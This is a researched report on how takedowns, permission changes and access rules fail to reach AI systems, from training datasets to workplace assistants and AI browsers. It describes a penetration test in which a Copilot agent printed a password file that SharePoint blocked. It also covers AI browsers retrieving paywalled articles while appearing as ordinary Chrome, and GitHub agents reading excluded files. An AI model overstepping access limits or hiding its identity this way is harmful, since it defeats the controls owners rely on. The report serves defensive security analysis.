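Developers seldom train on Common Crawl's raw text. They or somebody else first filter out junk and duplicates and save the rest as a new dataset. The best known is C4. It comes from a single 2019 crawl and was used to train Google's T5 and the first version of Meta's LLaMA, according to a table in *Common Crawl Visibility Checker*, a guide for people who want websites to appear in AI training data. Even if Common Crawl had erased every New York Times article from its files on the day the Times made its removal request in 2023, C4 would still have contained whatever Times text its makers had kept four years earlier.

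Other datasets draw on many crawls. RedPajama v2 uses 84, so an article that CCBot saved repeatedly has many chances to be included. FineWeb uses more than 96, and its maintainers keep adding new ones. A publisher that blocks CCBot today keeps its new articles out of FineWeb's later additions, but its old articles stay unless the maintainers remove them. Filtering may also keep a page in Common Crawl out of all these datasets.

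A takedown can reach less of the material at each step away from the original page.

| Where the text is | Who can act | What a takedown stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's website | Publisher | New visits and new crawls | Every copy already saved |
| Common Crawl's index | Common Crawl | Lookups in the search tool | The archive files |
| Common Crawl's archive files | Common Crawl | New downloads from Common Crawl | Files that developers already have, and datasets made from them |
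| Derived dataset, such as C4 | Each site that hosts it | New downloads from that site | Private copies, and models already trained |
| Model that anyone can download | Each site that hosts it | New downloads from that site | Copies on users' own computers |
| Model offered only as a service | The company that runs it | All public use, if the company withdraws the model | The company's own copy |

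BREIN has carried out takedowns at two of these stages. In August 2024 it forced the removal of a large collection of Dutch text for training AI. The collection contained material from tens of thousands of books, from news sites, and from film and television subtitles, and was not simply a copy of Common Crawl. Sterling (2024) reported in *Copyright group takes down Dutch language AI dataset* that the person offering it agreed to a cease-and-desist order and removed it from its download site. According to Digital Watch's *Dutch copyright group shuts down AI training dataset*, BREIN's director, Bastiaan van Ramshorst, said it was hard to determine whether AI companies had already used the collection, and how much.

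At least one Dutch language model, GEITje-7B, had been trained on the same collection, and it stayed online for about five months after the collection came down. BREIN had to pursue the model separately and got it taken offline in January 2025. About a week later the group took down a second Dutch model, whose maker had used many billions of words and word fragments from Dutch literature, news and textbooks. BREIN noted that until then anyone could download and run that model. A takedown has no effect on copies that people have already downloaded.

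BREIN removed whole models because a single article can't be deleted from a model. Training on an article slightly adjusts a very large number of numerical weights, and every other text in the training data adjusts the same weights. The model may later reproduce a memorised passage, but it contains no record of the article that an operator could find by its address and delete. The surest way to remove an article's influence is to train the model again without it. A company can also block certain outputs, but this leaves the weights unchanged.

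A model that runs only on its developer's servers is the easiest kind to withdraw, because the public has no copies, but it is also the kind publishers know least about. According to *Common Crawl Visibility Checker*, the big laboratories stopped disclosing their training data around 2023, so a publisher may have no way to show that its articles were used in training.

The last good opportunity to honour a removal request is just before training. The makers of Apertus, a Swiss model released in September 2025, applied publishers' opt-outs retroactively to the web crawl they were about to train on, according to Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*. With this approach, an old page can stay in its uneditable WARC file and still be left out of the training data. Common Crawl has saved sites' robots.txt files with each crawl since 2016, so developers can see when a site began to block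 crawlers, and the registry also lists publishers who objected by letter.

In 2024 the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* had recommended something similar on a larger scale: dedicated intermediaries that would filter Common Crawl openly and keep their filters up to date. Updates matter because a filter can only reflect objections made before it runs, so a publisher that opts out the day after training begins has to wait for the developer's next model.

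## Permission changes that reach an AI index late

A workplace assistant's index usually reflects a permission change within hours or days, much sooner than a trained model can. But the delay is harder to notice in an index, because only one person or group has lost access to the document and most of its readers should still get answers from it.

### From a shared file to an answer

Most workplace assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. Microsoft documents in detail how this works when Azure AI Search, a service companies use to build their own assistants, reads from SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing company files.

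Before anyone asks a question, a program called an indexer splits each document, such as a forty-page project plan, into chunks of a few paragraphs. For each chunk, the software usually computes an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. This lets the software match a question about cost to a passage about the budget. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats anyone who can read the embeddings as able to read the documents, citing work by Morris and colleagues showing that software can recover most of a text from its embedding.

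The indexer also works out who may read the plan. A SharePoint file normally inherits its permissions from its folder, which inherits them from the library and the site. The indexer combines these levels into one list of users and groups with access, and copies that list onto every chunk of the plan.

When an engineer asks what the project will cost, the software finds the chunks closest in meaning to the question. It then passes the model only those whose permission list includes the engineer or one of the engineer's groups. This filtering has to happen before the model sees the text because, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), ordinary permission rules can do little to constrain what a model writes afterward.

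A revoked permission can remain in the copied lists. If an administrator removes the engineer from the plan's access list at 10 a.m., the filter still uses the list the indexer copied the night before. No error appears, because the filter is working correctly with old information.

### Changes that a sync can miss

The next sync doesn't always correct the index's copy of the permissions. In the May 2026 preview of Azure AI Search's SharePoint feature, the indexer detects a change to a file's own permissions on its next successful run. It does not detect a permission change on a folder, library or site whose files inherit their permissions. An administrator has to request a refresh, and Microsoft warns that the index "serves stale ACL data" until then. This is a large exception because SharePoint files normally inherit their permissions, and the index can keep the old permissions for these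 files indefinitely. Earlier preview versions copied an item's permissions only when they first indexed it.

When a page is shared with a group, an AI index's list of the group's members can also be out of date. Google Cloud gives an example for Gemini Enterprise, its workplace assistant, in which a user has access to a page through a group. One kind of sync reads the pages and another reads who belongs to each group. Removing either the user from the group or the group from the page ends the user's access at the source, but the two changes may reach the assistant at different times.

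New text can also arrive before new permissions. Google's incremental sync runs every three hours by default and brings in new and edited content, but not deletions or identity data, including permissions. An administrator who sees this morning's edit in an answer could easily conclude that the whole index is current.

In December 2024, testers at Glean, which sells a workplace search assistant, noticed that changes affecting only permissions in SharePoint were no longer reaching Glean on time. The connector had been using a read-only right. Glean's *Security FAQ* says that switching to a right called "full control" fixed the problem, and that Microsoft had probably begun to enforce its own guidance on which right such programs need. Glean objects that a program that only reads should not need a right that also lets it write, but customers have to grant that right to keep Glean's copy of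 the permissions accurate.

### What vendors promise

Microsoft warns that permission changes might take up to 24 hours to appear in Copilot's synced connectors, because they arrive only with a full crawl. Most connectors run a full crawl daily by default, according to Microsoft's roadmap entry *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025). The 24-hour figure looks slightly optimistic, since the crawl itself takes time. The entry also announces more frequent permission syncs, which Microsoft marked as launched on October 20, 2026.

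Glean's *Connector refresh rates* lists separate schedules for content and identity data, and warns that these are defaults, not guarantees. Glean's *Using our identity schema to deliver personalized, permissions-aware results* says that crawling permissions can take exceptionally long at companies with hundreds of thousands of users. OpenAI's *Microsoft Teams app with admin-managed sync in ChatGPT* gives no figure, saying only that permission changes apply after the sync refreshes. Atlassian's *How Teamwork Graph connector permissions are kept in sync* describes what happens in its Rovo assistant when someone restricts a document, but not how soon.

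| Product | When a permission change should take effect |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, synced connectors | Within 24 hours, at the next full crawl; sooner with the permission syncs launched in October 2026 |
| Azure AI Search with SharePoint (preview) | At the next successful run for a file's own permissions; after a requested refresh for inherited ones |
| Gemini Enterprise, indexed data | After the relevant sync; administrators can schedule identity syncs from every 30 minutes to every 7 days |
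| Glean, OneDrive files | After processing a change notification or scheduled crawl; user data refreshes hourly and group data every 3 hours by default |
| ChatGPT, synced Teams messages (retired October 2026) | After the next refresh; no figure |
| Atlassian Rovo | No figure |

All of these are schedules or stated limits, not measured delays.

### Knostic's finding

Knostic, which sells protection against AI assistants revealing too much, found that a user who had lost access to a file could still get Microsoft 365 Copilot to reveal its contents. In *How We Discovered an Attack in Copilot's File Permissions*, Goldberg attributes this to a "likely" delay between the permission change and Copilot's sync. Knostic published its proof of concept after Microsoft had fixed the issue.

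Goldberg's account, only a few paragraphs long, does not give the date of the tests, how many there were, or how long Copilot kept answering after the user lost access. Few companies would worry about a delay of five minutes, but most would worry about two days. The account also does not explain whether the user lost access through the file, a folder or a group, or what Microsoft changed. A faster sync would shorten the delay without eliminating it, whereas having Copilot check the current permission before it answers would eliminate it. The account cites no Microsoft advisory that might settle which change was made.

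A sync delay is still the most plausible explanation. In the Microsoft Q&A support thread *Copilot Agent Still Providing Responses After SharePoint Permissions Changed* (2025), a user described a Copilot agent that kept answering from a SharePoint site after access to it had been blocked. A member of Microsoft's external staff replied in April 2025 that permission changes could take 24 to 48 hours to be reflected. That estimate comes from a support reply rather than a measurement, and the thread may concern a different fault from Knostic's.

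Microsoft now advertises immediate permission updates as an advantage of using Copilot with files inside Microsoft 365. It makes this claim in *Security risks for customers using other AI tools*, a white paper that argues against rival assistants. The paper's May 2026 comparison of four assistants doesn't test how quickly a withdrawn permission takes effect.

### How long the window lasts

Suppose an index syncs every 24 hours and each sync takes 2 hours to process. An administrator who revokes a permission just before a sync starts waits 2 hours for the change to take effect. One who just misses a sync waits 26 hours. If *S* is the time between syncs and *p* the processing time, then:

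> Average window = *S*/2 + *p* = 12 + 2 = 14 hours
>
> Longest window = *S* + *p* = 24 + 2 = 26 hours

Now suppose people ask about the file three times a day on average, at random moments. That is *q* = 0.125 questions an hour, or 1.75 expected questions in a window of *w* = 14 hours. The chance of at least one answer from the file is:

> 1 − e^(−*qw*) = 1 − e^(−1.75) ≈ 83%

This calculation assumes that the revocation is equally likely at any hour, that every sync succeeds and picks up the change, and that processing always takes two hours. It also assumes that questions arrive independently at a steady rate and that each one retrieves the file. The strongest assumption is that all three daily questions come from people who have lost access. If the three questions are instead spread evenly among thirty people, only one of whom has lost access, the chance of an improper answer in 14 hours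 falls to about 6%.

The 83% chance is for a 14-hour window. The average over all possible windows, from 2 to 26 hours, is about 75%, because short windows lower the chance more than long ones raise it. A failed sync adds 24 hours to the wait.

The risk also depends on the time of day when access is revoked. If the sync starts at midnight and all three questions come between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., a revocation at 10 a.m. leaves seven working hours exposed, and the chance of an improper answer rises to about 93%. A revocation at 5 p.m. takes effect at 2 a.m., before anyone is likely to ask. An administrator who can't wait until evening may be able to start a sync manually.

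More frequent syncs help until processing accounts for most of the delay. With hourly syncs and the same two hours of processing, the average window is 2.5 hours and the chance is about 27%. Even if a sync began the moment the permission changed, the chance would be 22%.

### Copying the documents or fetching them live

A federated connector queries the source for each search, so it has no copied access list to go out of date. If SharePoint has stopped the engineer from opening the project plan, a live search should not return it.

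Companies still choose synced connectors because an index is faster and often finds better results. Google Cloud warns that search quality may be lower with federation because the data isn't indexed. With federation, the assistant depends on the source's own search and has to wait for a reply to every question. ChatGPT's live SharePoint search also covers only six file types and leaves out files larger than 100 MiB, according to OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT*. An index needs storage, however, and the first sync of a large collection can take hours.

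The two designs also send different information outside the company. A synced connector may copy whole collections of documents to the assistant's vendor, including many that nobody will ask about. A federated connector fetches only what a question needs, but it sends the question to the source's operator. A question such as "Is the Leeds office closing?" can be sensitive even if no document comes back. Google Cloud's *Set up a Microsoft SharePoint data store* warns that the operator may link queries to the user's identity, and that one query may go to every federated source the company has enabled.

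Live fetching doesn't remove text that an assistant has already fetched. The engineer's earlier conversation may still contain a summary of the plan, and the engineer can read that summary without another request to SharePoint. OpenAI tells users to test a policy change in a new conversation.

OpenAI has tried both synced and live connectors. In October 2025 it offered business customers a synced SharePoint connector that made new and changed files available within an hour, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *ChatGPT Enterprise Connects to SharePoint Online* (2025). A year later it retired its administrator-managed synced connectors and directed customers to live ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* do not give a reason, so it is unclear whether stale permissions were the cause. Microsoft is expanding both types. Besides its federated connectors, it planned an October 2026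 release of synced connectors that employees can set up themselves, according to Topedia's *Self-Serve Sync Connectors in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat (Preview)*.

### Checking the copy or asking the source

An assistant that keeps an index can apply the copied lists before, during or after its search. Filtering afterwards is simple but can lose good results. If the engineer may read only two of the ten closest chunks that a search returns, the engineer gets two, even if other permitted chunks were slightly further down. If the engineer may read 5% of the collection, and those documents are scattered at random, the software needs about 200 candidates to find ten it can use. A separate index for each role avoids the extra searching, but a chunk that five roles share must be stored five times. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes this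 duplication.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, finds that late checks are also far riskier than early ones, and cites two studies in which checks inside the database stopped all leakage between customers. But even a perfect filter gives the wrong result if its access list is wrong. The survey also cites work by Thornton in which some defences remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the documents' labels were randomly corrupted. The errors in an outdated access list are not random, because after a revocation the list is wrong about exactly the people the organisation has just decided to exclude.

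An assistant can combine the two approaches by using its index to find the best ten chunks and then checking at the source whether the user may still read the documents they came from. This keeps most of the index's search quality and adds at most ten permission checks to each question. The assistant would drop the project plan as soon as SharePoint stopped allowing the engineer to read it, even if the copied list still named the engineer. The operator also has to decide what happens when the source doesn't respond. If the assistant then falls back on the copied lists, it could again use documents that the user is no longer allowed to read.

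## Restrictions that exist only on the screen

Checking a user's permission at the source before each answer helps only if the source would refuse the request. Some restrictions exist only in the interface, so the server still delivers the content, as with the university's hidden download button.

An interface can withhold an action or hide the text. SharePoint's Restricted View lets someone read a contract but leaves out the copy command. Many paywalls hide the text, for example by placing a subscription notice over a news article.

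### Reading without copying

Restricted View is a SharePoint permission level that lets people list the documents on a site and read them in a web browser, but not copy, download or print them. A company might use it to let a contractor read a price list but not keep a copy.

SharePoint has related settings that block downloads. Microsoft's *Block downloads for view-only files in SharePoint and OneDrive* describes one of them by what people see on the screen, saying they "won't see options to download, print, or copy the file". Administrators can also block downloads for a whole site. Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways* describes that policy as a control for sites with very sensitive material, so organisations may rely on these settings to protect important documents.

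Pen Test Partners, a British company, tests its clients' security by imitating attackers. *Exploiting Copilot AI for SharePoint* (Barradell-Johns, 2025) describes one such test at an unnamed client. The team's account had Restricted View of a file whose name suggested it held passwords. An encrypted spreadsheet of extremely sensitive information was stored beside it. SharePoint blocked the team from opening or downloading the password file. The team then asked the site's Copilot agent, an assistant that answers questions about the site's files, for the file's contents. The agent printed them, and the passwords opened the spreadsheet.

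SharePoint's permission model allowed the account to view the file, but every method of opening it in the browser failed. Barradell-Johns wrote that the company was still investigating why. His *Bypass SharePoint Restricted View to exfiltrate data using Copilot AI and more…* (2025), published two weeks later, reports that in his own test environment, plain text files under Restricted View would not open in SharePoint's usual text viewer but did open in another of its reading tools. It doesn't explain what happened at the client, but part of the failure there may have been a limitation of the viewer rather than a deliberate restriction.

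The later tests are better evidence about copying because they don't depend on a client's unknown settings. Barradell-Johns used an account whose only access to the files was Restricted View. The web page blocked copying and downloading, but the agent returned the same text in a chat, where he could copy it. He reports that this worked with plain text, Word and PDF files.

Barradell-Johns could also copy the content without AI, by writing it down or by running text-recognition software on pictures of the screen. SharePoint sent a restricted Word document to the browser as an image, but it included a spreadsheet's figures in the page as readable data. He concluded that nobody should rely on Restricted View to protect data from a motivated attacker.

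The agent also left less of a trace. When he read one test file through the agent and another directly, only the second showed a recent view in its details. Microsoft has separate monitoring tools that show administrators who used an agent and which files it read, but a colleague who looked at the file's list of viewers would see no sign that it had been read through the agent.

### A right to read and a right to extract

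Tony Redmond, who writes about Microsoft's office software, responded within a week in the Office 365 for IT Pros article *Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online*. He was disappointed with the findings and saw nothing new in them. He wrote that Copilot always works as a signed-in user and can use only data that the user's account can reach. An attacker must therefore take over an account first, and an organisation with a compromised account has a serious problem whether or not it uses Copilot. Redmond added that the client could have applied labels that stop Copilot from extracting a file's text, or hidden the whole site from Copilot's searches.

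He conceded that Copilot makes searching much easier for an attacker and leaves no entry in a file's list of recent viewers. He guessed that the client had a block-download policy in force.

In part of his reply, Redmond assumed the passwords were in the encrypted spreadsheet, and argued that Excel's password protection is too weak to keep Microsoft's search index out. But according to Barradell-Johns, the passwords were in the text file next to the spreadsheet, and the team used them to open it.

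The finding about Restricted View stands despite the argument about compromised accounts, which is sound for secrecy in general. Organisations apply that setting to people with legitimate accounts, whom they trust to read a document but not to take a copy. A contractor with a Copilot licence could use his own account to ask the agent for the text of the price list.

Microsoft's encryption system has separate rights for reading a document (VIEW) and copying text from it (EXTRACT). The distinction is older than Copilot. According to Microsoft's guidance for administrators, if a file's encryption gives a user VIEW but not EXTRACT, Copilot won't summarise the file, though it can give the user a link to open it. So Microsoft treats an answer from Copilot as a form of extraction, which makes sense because the user can paste the answer anywhere.

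By that standard, Redmond is right about reading, because the agent didn't let the account read anything its permissions prohibited. But Redmond is wrong about copying, because Restricted View denied the account the right to copy and the agent supplied text that the account could copy. This is a parity gap between two Microsoft products using the same stored file.

Redmond's complaint about poor administration is also partly fair. Nobody should keep passwords in a text file, and a label without the EXTRACT right would have stopped Copilot from displaying the contents. But an administrator would have had to know that Copilot honours one kind of copying ban and not another. Microsoft does warn about a similar problem with an older rights-management setting in some SharePoint libraries. The setting forbids copying, but it applies to a file only when somebody downloads it. Copilot can still summarise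 the stored file, so Microsoft tells administrators to use encryption labels instead.

When a user opens an encrypted document in Microsoft's Edge browser, the built-in Copilot can use the text in the active tab even without the EXTRACT right, unless the organisation has set up data loss prevention, a separate set of rules, for the browser. By then the document is on the user's screen, and an assistant in the browser is well placed to read it.

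### Paywalls over text and paywalls on the server

News sites use two main types of paywall. With a *client-side overlay*, the server sends the whole article to every visitor, and a script on the page covers it with a request to subscribe or log in. With a *server-side paywall*, the server sends the full text only after confirming that the visitor is a subscriber. The two can look identical to a reader without a subscription.

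In October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. A week later, for Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025), two researchers asked Atlas and Comet, a similar browser from the AI search company Perplexity, for the full text of a subscriber-only article of about 9,000 words in the MIT Technology Review. Both browsers retrieved it. The researchers then gave the same request to the ordinary chat versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity. Both replied that they could not access the article, because the magazine had blocked the companies' crawlers.

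The comparison works well because the article, the request and the companies stayed the same while the client changed. The magazine's block on crawlers stopped the chat products but didn't apply to a browser, and its overlay didn't stop an agent that could read the text underneath. National Geographic and the Philadelphia Inquirer also use overlays, while the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg use server-side paywalls. However, the test covers only one article, and the researchers don't report how often they repeated the request.

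The technology site Gadgets 360 tried the same thing after the Columbia article appeared, but the browsers did not get access, according to MediaPost's *Pushing Past The Paywall*, which relies on a report in the Indian newspaper Madhyamam. This account is second-hand, and it is unclear whether the website or the browsers refused. The magazine may have changed its paywall, the AI companies may have changed their products, or the result may have differed because an agent's behaviour can vary between attempts. If the magazine was still sending the full text, the refusal depended on the agent, and a different agent might not have refused.

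Agents may also get different results because they read pages differently. An agent that works only from screenshots sees the subscription notice, as a person would. In the lawsuit described below, the court found that Comet's assistant navigates Amazon's site from screenshots. In the Columbia test, Comet presumably read the page's text as well, since screenshots alone would not have shown it the hidden article.

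Crawlers can also get past an overlay simply by not running the page's scripts. A crawler first requests a page and receives its HTML, the code that contains or describes the content. Running the scripts is a later step that takes more computing power. Google's *Understand the JavaScript SEO basics* explains that the first step is enough for sites whose HTML already contains all the content. Google's crawler also runs scripts, but many others don't, including Common Crawl's. If the article is in the HTML and a script adds the overlay, a crawler that doesn't run scripts gets the article without the notice. If the article itself is fetched by a script, the same crawler gets an almost empty page.

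The table shows what each kind of visitor can read, assuming that the site doesn't turn the visitor away at the start.

| Visitor | Overlay paywall | Server-side paywall |
|---|---|---|
| Person without a subscription | The notice, and perhaps a preview | The notice, and perhaps a preview |
| Crawler that does not run scripts | The full article, if it is in the HTML | Only what the server sends to non-subscribers |
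| Agent working only from screenshots | What the person sees | What the person sees |
| Agent reading the page's text | The full article | Only what the server sends to non-subscribers |
| Agent in a subscriber's session | The full article | The full article |

In the last row, the subscriber and the AI system can both read the article, so there is no parity gap in reading. A publisher may still object to an AI company receiving the text, but either kind of paywall only distinguishes subscribers from everyone else.

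The Columbia researchers also found a restriction within Atlas, which seemed to avoid reading pages from media companies that were suing OpenAI. Comet did not avoid them. When asked to summarise an article from PCMag, whose owner had sued OpenAI, Atlas drew on tweets about the article, syndicated versions and other outlets' coverage. For a New York Times article, it summarised reporting on the same topic from four other news organisations. Some of the PCMag article's substance probably still reached the user, and a paywall on PCMag's own site could not have prevented that.

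In 2023, OpenAI switched off an early browsing feature in ChatGPT after users found that it could get them past paywalls. The Decoder pointed out in *OpenAI disables ChatGPT browsing with clumsy justification* that many widely available tools did the same.

### Why a website takes the agent for a person

Each request from a browser includes a *user-agent string*, a line of text that identifies the software. For crawlers such as GPTBot, this string contains the crawler's name. According to the Columbia researchers, Atlas and Comet appeared in a site's logs as ordinary Google Chrome sessions, so a site that tried to block them would risk blocking its human readers too.

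Other clues are also weak when an agent works inside a person's browser. The request comes from the person's own computer and carries the cookies that show the person is signed in. The agent may click faster or more regularly than people do, but a site has to infer from this behaviour that an agent is clicking.

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay out of the parts of its site that need a login. Amazon alleged that Perplexity's assistant, Comet, did neither and that Amazon could not tell Comet's activity from a customer's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity had declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity under anti-hacking laws in November 2025, and a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

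The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction on August 4, 2026. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's explanation that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Because only the user's browser communicates with Amazon, the court concluded that the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers and that the assistant is a tool.

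Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the decision is narrow. The court did not decide what would happen if an AI company's own servers contacted the website, and it did not stop Amazon from enforcing its terms as a contract. It also sent the case back to the lower court for further proceedings, as Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) notes. For now, though, anti-hacking law gives little help to a site that wants to treat a customer and the customer's agent differently when the agent works through the customer's browser.

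### The browsers after the test

Nobody can repeat the Atlas test today. OpenAI scheduled the browser to stop working on August 9, 2026, less than a year after its release. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that the browser's functions were moving into a new ChatGPT desktop app. Websites can learn more about some of the replacements than others.

The desktop app has a built-in browser with its own cookies and logins. OpenAI also offers a Chrome extension. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends the extension for tasks that need the person's existing Chrome profile and signed-in sessions, so the extension is likely to be as hard for a site to recognise as Atlas was. A third option, a cloud browser, runs on OpenAI's servers and can continue a task in the background.

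According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the cloud browser identifies itself by adding a cryptographic signature to each request, which a website can check against a public key that OpenAI publishes. Anyone can copy a user-agent string, but only the holder of the matching private key can produce a valid signature. An earlier ChatGPT agent was already signing its requests in August 2025. Willison logged one that had the user-agent string of an ordinary Mac browser and a signature that expired after an hour. A website could have identified that request as ChatGPT's by checking the signature, but the user-agent string alone would have made it look like a person's.

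Because the cloud browser signs its requests, a website can block it without blocking people. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* warns users that a site may block the cloud browser even though the site works normally in their own browser. OpenAI's guidance for website owners says that the cloud browser could not log in to sites at launch, but MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes it logging in after the user types a password into a form that the model can't see. The cloud browser could presumably get past a server-side paywall with a subscriber's login, unless the publisher recognises the signature and refuses access.

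No court order requires Comet to identify itself, since the injunction is no longer in effect. No one seems to have published a repeat of the MIT Technology Review test on Comet or OpenAI's newer browsers, so it isn't clear whether they still return text from beneath an overlay. The agents could decline to do so as a matter of policy, as Atlas did with some publishers, but website owners can't count on that.

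### Deterrents and failed restrictions

An overlay paywall can only deter readers, because the publisher has already sent the article to their device. A script can make the text awkward to reach but can't reliably keep readers from it. Google added a warning about this to its advice for website owners in August 2025, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search On JavaScript-Based Paywalls* (2025) reported. Google's *Fix Search-related JavaScript problems* says that hiding delivered text with a script "isn't a reliable way to limit access" and that a paywall should send the full content only after confirming the subscription.

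Publishers had a reason to accept a weak barrier. Media Operator's *SEO strategies for paywalled content* describes the conflict between keeping an article closed to non-subscribers and letting search engines read it to attract visitors who might subscribe. An overlay lets search engines read the whole article but deters most people, because few know how to look behind it or would bother. A reader with an AI browser doesn't need to know that the hidden text is there, so the same overlay has lost much of its value as a deterrent.

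The magazine's block on crawlers stopped the clients it named. It didn't cover the browsers because they didn't identify themselves as crawlers, and this kind of rule can only block visitors that do.

Restricted View also deterred people at a screen from copying a document, though they could always photograph it or write it out. It was a stronger deterrent for long documents. Typing out 9,000 words at 40 words a minute would take someone almost four hours, while an agent can return that much text in minutes.

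Microsoft can't prevent someone from photographing the screen, but it could have made Copilot obey the Restricted View setting. The Copilot agent worked from the stored content on Microsoft's side, so Microsoft could have refused the request before any text reached the user, as it already did for encrypted files without the EXTRACT right. Restricted View was therefore a failed restriction on copying through Copilot.

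The password file at the unnamed client is harder to classify. If somebody had chosen to stop that account from opening the file, Copilot completely bypassed the restriction. If SharePoint's viewers merely couldn't display the file, nobody had forbidden the account to read the passwords, and an accidental limitation had been mistaken for protection.

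## Rules that cover one product or feature and miss another

Microsoft designed Restricted View for people reading documents, and publishers put overlay paywalls in front of people reading the news. A rule written specifically for AI can also leave a gap. The hypothetical law firm, for example, switched off one AI assistant but missed another.

A single product may include a chat panel, a writing aid, an agent that carries out tasks, a phone app and an API. These may all read the same files or call the same model, but each may have its own code for checking the rules. A rule misses any feature that can reach a resource but doesn't check the rule. A new feature can reach the resource the day it launches, but it doesn't check the rule until somebody builds that check. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of denying access by default, the feature could not read anything until then.

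In the Bing case, people got an error page while an AI system got the content. By contrast, when a rule about AI misses a feature, the person may be free to read the file. The rule stops one AI feature from using the file, but another feature, sometimes in the same window, can still read it.

### GitHub Copilot's excluded files

GitHub Copilot is an assistant for programmers, separate from Microsoft's public chat assistant and office assistant, which are also called Copilot. It suggests code as a programmer types and answers questions in a chat panel. It also has agents that can read a project, edit files and run commands. Agent mode works inside the code editor, the command-line tool (CLI) works in a window for typed commands, and the coding agent works on GitHub's servers. GitHub had renamed the coding agent the cloud agent by April 2026, according to *GitHub Copilot Latest Updates*.

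Companies can use a setting called *content exclusion* to list files that Copilot should ignore, such as any file named secrets.json, but programmers can still open those files. GitHub (2024) made the setting generally available on November 12, 2024. Copilot would not suggest code inside an excluded file or use its contents for suggestions elsewhere or answers in chat.

In April 2026, GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* warned that the CLI, the coding agent and agent mode "do not support content exclusion". Suppose a programmer asks the chat panel to explain secrets.json, and the panel can't use the file because it is excluded. The programmer then switches to agent mode and asks why customers can't log in. The agent may open secrets.json while looking for the cause, even though the second request didn't mention the file.

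According to GitHub's overview of the setting, the client, such as the Copilot extension in a code editor, sends GitHub the address of the current repository, and GitHub's server returns the exclusion rules. The files are often already on the programmer's computer, where GitHub's server can't block access to them. The client has to request the rules and skip the listed files, so nothing stops a client built without that step from reading them.

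Even a client that has the step may use old rules. Editors that have already loaded the rules can take up to 30 minutes to pick up a change, although Vim fetches them each time the programmer opens a file.

| Date | Coverage of content exclusion |
|---|---|
| November 12, 2024 | Generally available for code completion and chat |
| January 23, 2025 | Preview begins for Copilot on GitHub's website |
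| February 26, 2026 | Administrators can manage the rules through an API, in preview |
| April 2026 | Documentation lists the CLI, the coding or cloud agent, and agent mode in editors as unsupported |
| Shortly before September 2, 2026 | Documentation still lists agent mode and edit mode in editors as unsupported |
| September 2, 2026 | The GitHub Copilot app and the CLI apply the rules |

GitHub (2025) announced the extension to the website as a preview, and the documentation from just before the September 2026 release still described it as one. The API described in GitHub's *Copilot Content Exclusion REST API in public preview* (2026) made it easier for a large organisation to apply the rules to all its repositories, but it did not make the agents obey them.

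The September 2 release came almost 22 months after exclusion became generally available, though some of the agents did not exist for all of that time. GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* says Copilot won't use excluded files as context in the app or the CLI. It does not mention the cloud agent or the agent mode in code editors. The April warning, which GitHub also published with the cloud agent's new name, covered both, and the later overview still listed agent mode and edit mode as unsupported. The cloud agent, agent mode and edit mode therefore probably remained uncovered after the release, in which case Copilot has not yet reached parity.

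Even in features that support them, the rules do not apply to repositories on remote file systems or to symbolic links, which make one file available at a second location. The gap with symbolic links is much the same fault as in MITRE's example of the chip register with an unprotected mirror address. A code editor may also give Copilot information from an excluded file, such as the definition of a term that the programmer's code uses.

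GitHub disclosed these limits, but an administrator could easily miss some of them. The overview warned about agent mode and edit mode but left out the CLI and the cloud agent, which the instructions page covered. GitHub's suggested test tries one inline suggestion and one chat question. Both features support exclusion, so a company could pass the test while its agents continued to read the excluded files.

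Agents are also harder to restrict than a chat panel. An agent that runs commands can start another program, and that program may read an excluded file and print part of it. Blocking the agent's own file reader wouldn't necessarily prevent this. GitHub's announcement does not explain how the CLI handles such output.

### A coding error in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The GitHub agents behaved as GitHub's documentation described. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot broke a rule that it was supposed to follow.

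Organisations that use Microsoft 365 can put a *sensitivity label*, such as Confidential, on a document or email. They can then write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that forbids Copilot from processing items with that label. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes the site team's test of such a policy, using a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot Chat replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but could not disclose the content. Microsoft intends the policy to work this way. Copilot may reveal that the item exists but should not use its contents.

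The team ran this test after Microsoft repaired a fault in the policy. Until then, Copilot Chat could summarise labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders even when a DLP policy prohibited it. Other folders did not appear to be affected. Microsoft recorded the fault as CW1226324 and attributed it to a "code issue". The evidence for the fault is strong because Microsoft admitted it to its customers.

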